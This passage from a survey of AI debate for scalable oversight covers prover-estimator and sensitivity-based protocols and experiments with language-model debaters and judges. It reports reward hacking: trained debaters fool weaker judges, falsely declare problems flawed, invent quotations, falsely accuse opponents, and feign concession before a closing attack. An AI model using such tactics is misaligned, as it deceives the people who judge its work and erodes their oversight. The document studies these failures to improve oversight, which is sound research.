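Saying "too high" also has an average payoff of 0. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the judge couldn't decide what to do with "one of these steps is wrong, and I don't know which." Here Bob can say the same thing in numbers without losing anything.

But if Alice knew which sub-claim was false, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9, so Bob's ignorance is safe only when Alice doesn't know either. A reader asked about this case in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the first version. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and methods, such as two copies of one model, and that the guarantee would not hold if Alice were a stronger model.

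### Stability and the guarantee

Bob could also abuse the right to be vague by spreading small doubts over a sound argument. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims only slightly affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a ρ of 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false. If a conclusion needs a majority of the sub-claims and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4.

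The protocol fixes ρ in advance and multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so that the last round has a weight of 1. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either keep lying until the judge catches him or return to the truth and contradict himself. When the argument is stable, the growing stakes make his final loss larger than anything he gained earlier.

If Alice is honest, can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument, the theorem guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of times she breaks a claim down. If she gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> multiplied by the share of questions she gets right. Bob's strategy works even if her argument isn't stable, so he can win against an obfuscated argument. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly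 on all but a small share of questions.

The result holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still win some debates with a false answer. The theorem shows that Bob's strategy exists, but the procedure used in the proof can't be run, because it requires the right answers. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion.

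### True arguments that still lose

This protection puts honest debaters with fragile arguments at a disadvantage. For example, a true claim might rest on ten sub-claims, each resting on ten more, so that all 100 final steps must be right. If the designers set ρ to 4 and Bob is honest, Alice scores 1/4<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.016. But Bob can say that the claim is false and that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, which gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. His probabilities are consistent at every level, and Alice can gain only 0.01 at the end by showing that one step is certain, so Bob does better by lying. Setting ρ to 10 would stop him, but it would shrink the reward for honesty to 0.001, and training would need many more debates to detect it.

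In comments on the 2025 summary, Barnes admired the mathematics but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Her original problem was how to tell honest arguments of a certain kind from dishonest ones, and she had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved her examples. She also pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

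Irving agreed with her overall assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had written that stability was "required for usefulness, but not for safety", and that nobody yet knew whether most questions have stable arguments. The July 2026 revision argues that rejecting fragile arguments is justified because the protocol can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. It adds that Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and that training will push her to look for it.

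How often she could find one is an empirical question. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof, using the earlier definition of stability, that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible. They then asked whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having debaters write computer-checkable proofs for mathematics, where one wrong step ruins a proof, and reserving the protocol for less exact claims.

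Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens when human judges share a bias. Alice chooses the sub-claims, so she could steer the debate towards ones that people misjudge, and Bob would lose points for correct estimates. Irving called this a big issue that needed more work.

### Checking whether an argument is too fragile

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims, but now she says whether each is true or false. Bob wins the debate at once if he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. He never has to estimate whether any sub-claim is true.

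Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them are and do. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. Those errors are among the two-thirds she listed as supporting the claim. If Bob picks one of these at random, his chance of finding an error is at least

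(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Sixteen independent tries would expose her about 99 per cent of the time, since (3/4)<sup>16</sup> is about 0.01.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error, and Bob would have to check them all to be sure. The rules let him point this out and win, even if Alice is right. Of these protocols, this one comes closest to the 2018 idea of justified ignorance, because Bob can win without finding a flaw by proving from the structure of the argument that one would be too hard to find.

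It also limits the opposite abuse, because Bob can't use this objection against every argument. The designers set a maximum sensitivity, and a calculation shows whether Alice's argument exceeds it. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. If Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of hitting an error in a false argument is at least 1/ρ. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 in favour, ρ is 50.

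Alice can also win without being sure about every paper. If 80 of the 99 papers support her claim but she is sure of only 66, she can list the other 14 as not supporting it. Bob samples only from the 66, so she still wins. Claiming a paper she is unsure about would risk the debate for no benefit. But if she is sure of only 50, she loses under a limit of 4. She can't win by saying there is too little evidence, because she has to begin by answering yes or no.

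The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee covers each question instead of an average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

It still needs many runs when arguments have several levels. Bob has to hit an error at every level, so with *d* levels his chance of catching a lie may be as low as 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and catching a lie 99 per cent of the time takes about 293 runs, each ending in at most one human judgement. Checking everything would take 99<sup>3</sup> judgements, or nearly a million. If the designers raised the limit ρ to 50 to let fragile arguments through, Bob's chance could fall to 1 in 125,000.

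Better rules of the same kind can't remove the need for so many human judgements. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if even the best way of breaking down a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at each of *d* levels, any protocol that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements. In the three-level example, 99 per cent reliability requires at least about 63. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different, and that a protocol can get information about human judgement only by asking people questions. In other areas of computer science, researchers have built much stronger protocols by examining how the judge works inside. Li and his co-authors thought this implausible for human judges, since it would require someone to "read the code" behind a person's judgement.

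## Experiments with language models: whether debaters and judges reward honest uncertainty

The main experiments with language-model debaters have never rewarded them for showing that a debate cannot settle a question, so the 2018 hope remains untested in its original form. The experiments do show how training affects a debater's willingness to concede, whether debaters can tell when they are losing, and how judges treat answers that express doubt.

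### Debates with assigned answers

Early experiments ruled out honest uncertainty by design. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue about a story that the judge couldn't read, as Michael and colleagues had done with people. Each copy had to defend its assigned answer. Judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, but the debaters could not decline to answer or state a probability.

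Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains for debate over consultancy. In some of their debates, one debater chose its own answer, so it could avoid defending one it thought was wrong. Its opponent had to argue against that answer even if it thought the answer was right, and neither debater could win by saying that it didn't know.

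Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on reading comprehension questions by having them debate copies of themselves. They also trained a judge model to give calibrated probabilities. The debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time and were trained only to win.

Assigned answers also distort the usual comparison between debate and consultancy. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time will mislead some judges, so debate looks better than it would against a consultant who could choose which answer to defend. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the consultant argue for its own answer. In their debates, a proposer wrote a solution and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Both could win or both could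 lose, so the critic could agree without losing.

On code and logic problems, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, the gain was 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no benefit. Critics erred mostly by agreeing with wrong solutions, and seldom invented objections to right ones. But Elasky and colleagues did not train the critics to win, and a critic that couldn't tell whether a solution was right still had to agree or disagree.

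### Small models in prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) came closer to testing a reward for honest uncertainty. They trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives probabilities instead of naming a flaw.

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Once the prover had broken this claim down to a simple enough sub-claim, a stronger commercial model checked the sub-claim several times, and the majority verdict was treated as the truth. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou later tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

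The estimator was trained to minimise its Brier score, a proper scoring rule that gives a penalty of (*y* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a true sub-claim and 0 for a false one. The prover received a higher reward for exposing bad estimates and for making sub-claims that led to the correct final answer.

The estimator barely improved. Its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its Brier score fluctuated. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were near 50 per cent at every level, although it had access to the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative in the smallest model and close to zero in the larger ones. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

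The Brier score discourages bluffing. If a sub-claim is 60 per cent likely to be true, an estimate of 60 per cent receives a penalty of 0.24 on average, while an estimate of 99 per cent receives about 0.39. But an estimate of 50 per cent receives only 0.25, so an estimator with weak evidence reduces its penalty by just 0.01 if it works out the probability instead of defaulting to 50 per cent. Noise in the checking model's verdicts could easily hide a difference that small.

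The prover was supposed to penalise lazy answers by challenging them, as in the original protocol. But Guan and Hou's prover never learned to exploit estimates near 50 per cent, so always answering "I don't know" went largely unpunished.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and learning. The theory shows that good strategies exist and earn high rewards, but training improves a model in small steps, and the rewards may be too noisy to guide it to those strategies. They call the failure structural, yet they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations and say that the result does not refute the protocol. This caution is right, because an estimator that cannot learn to judge simple statements about a passage is weak evidence of how a capable one would behave. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the checking model's verdicts, whereas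 in the original protocol it has to compete for its reward. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Training debaters to win before a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used larger models and a simpler payoff. They trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles, Alice and Bob, on competition mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

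When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob.

Alice could not honestly plead ignorance, because her instructions required a final answer and said that all the questions were solvable. In training without Bob, however, she learned a dishonest version of the plea, declaring the problem flawed. This was one of the tricks that won high rewards for wrong answers, and she still tried it occasionally in debates. A judge who can't check such a claim may reward it. Irving and colleagues saw this danger in accepting pleas of ignorance too easily.

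Bob's prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. If Alice is right and Bob concedes, she will probably get all eight votes and he will get nothing. If he complains about ambiguous wording and changes a single vote, he gets 0.125. Kenton and colleagues saw him learn this kind of quibble, which sometimes earned part of the reward but rarely a majority. Irving and colleagues had suggested graded scores to curb bluffing, but a score based on the judge's doubts rewards Bob for making the judge less certain.

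Another version of the prompt gave Bob an honest option when he was unsure: if he could find no error, he should direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. Training produced the same quibbling with either prompt. Bob's failure to concede probably wasn't just a lack of knowledge, since the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when the team trained it directly on the correct answers. In preliminary runs, allowing draws gave results no better than training Alice alone.

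Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit on his critiques, he soon won almost every debate. With a limit but a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, accept that Bob may lie, because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to make Alice accurate. It also means Alice is the one who needs to be able to say "I don't know", and the experiment gave her no reward for doing so.

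In July 2026 another team reported a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the critic was also rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the closing turn, when the solver could no longer reply. This shows that a debater can use a concession to set up an attack, but the published curves came from a single random seed, so they do not show how common the tactic would be.

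It's unclear whether critics need this training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the training in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. If that holds more widely, developers could skip the training and keep a critic that still concedes. But the test covered only 28 questions, and Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one.

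### Debaters who expect to win

Even well-designed scoring may not help a debater that can't tell when it is losing. In the earlier example of graded scores, conceding scores −0.1, while a bluff scores 0.6 if it works and −0.8 if it fails, so bluffing has the higher expected score whenever its chance of working is above one half. A debater that wrongly believes its bluff will probably work will therefore bluff.

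In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this kind of self-assessment in 60 debates between ten models. The models argued assigned sides of six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, they privately stated their chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Since only one side can win, the two debaters' figures should add up to about 100.

The models' average confidence that they would win was 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches, before either model had seen the other's case, and rose to 83.3 per cent by the end. In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides finished above 75 per cent. Some models might reasonably have expected to beat weaker opponents, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent,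 average confidence began at 50.0 per cent and rose to 57.1.

The models gave their last estimate of their chance of winning before seeing the opponent's closing speech, but a calibrated debater would allow for a good reply. AI judges often disagreed about who had won, so the experiment can't show how accurate any single estimate was. But if two opponents each claim a 75 per cent chance, their estimates are too high taken together, because only one of them can win.

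When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why the opponent might win, the models' confidence rose less, from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent. The models weren't rewarded for the confidence they stated, so the study doesn't show what they would say if accuracy were rewarded. Training could also teach a debater to concede in losing positions even if it never learned to state its chances correctly.

Newer tests have found similar overconfidence in debates where models try to reach the right answer together. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), each model gave the maximum confidence score of 100 between 78.5 and 95.6 per cent of the time. One model's confidence averaged 98.1 on a set of hard arithmetic problems, but it got only 14.4 per cent of them right. Confidence was also less informative in debate than when models checked their own work alone. One model's average confidence differed by 4.2 points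 between right and wrong answers when it worked alone, but by only 1.4 points in debate.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that debaters' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether their answers were right. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those between 0.6 and 0.7. Since the debaters weren't competing, a zero-sum reward can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

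*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training that rewards models for stating calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and for using one another's confidence to reach correct answers. That reward depends on knowing the correct answers, which supervisors won't have for the questions that debate is meant to handle.

### Judges who mark down doubt

A debater that recognises its own ignorance still has to persuade the judge, and model judges tend to penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested several of them on answers containing phrases that express certainty or doubt. All of them, including GPT-4o, were biased against both kinds of phrase, but more strongly against expressions of doubt.

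*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same preference when models scored job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about a fifth lower. Three methods of reducing the bias helped overall, but some models kept it or became more biased. An instruction to reward justified ignorance might therefore work with only some judges.

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), debating models were also more likely to change their answers when their opponent was more confident. The experimenters had told the models to be confident, and confident opponents may also have had better arguments, so this is weaker evidence than the tests of judges.

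People may treat honest admissions of ignorance more fairly than language models do. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models penalised expressions of uncertainty but people did not.

These tests of hedging cover only part of what the 2018 proposal requires. A debater that says "I think the answer is 12" has hedged, while one that shows that the available evidence fits both 12 and 15 has justified its ignorance. A judge that marks down doubtful wording might still accept that justification, but the tests do not measure this.

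### Debates that can end unresolved

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built a debate system for questions, such as whether free will exists, on which better reasoning could always overturn the current answer. Each model keeps a written record of its beliefs, including its main thesis, supporting claims and open uncertainties. The models challenge one another's records, and a defender may refute a challenge, concede it or defer.

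Another model, the adjudicator, scores both sides from 0 to 1 for logic and ethics. If the weighted scores differ by less than a set threshold, the verdict is "unresolved" and the defender must add the open question to its record. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, scores of 0.90 and 0.85 produce this verdict, but so do 0.20 and 0.15. The verdict can therefore mean either that both sides argued well or that neither said anything useful. It doesn't require either side to show that the debate can't settle the question.

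The system gives models some reason to abandon weak claims. It tells each model to increase the strength of its thesis, which is

average strength of its claims × *n*/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of claims. Three claims with a strength of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60. Dropping the weak one gives 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675. Losing an exchange weakens the defender's record and winning one strengthens it, but an open uncertainty does not enter the formula. A model in a losing exchange would therefore do better to get an "unresolved" verdict, whether or not the doubt was justified.

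Giovannelli and Kent designed the system to help models revise their beliefs together, so they use thesis strength to guide what the models write next, not as a training reward. They tested the system with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. In the free-will debates, a model arguing as an empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic, and one arguing from a belief in the supernatural did better when the adjudicator scored only ethics, although their arguments were similar. So changing the adjudicator's values can change who wins an exchange, and may also change which questions the debate leaves open.
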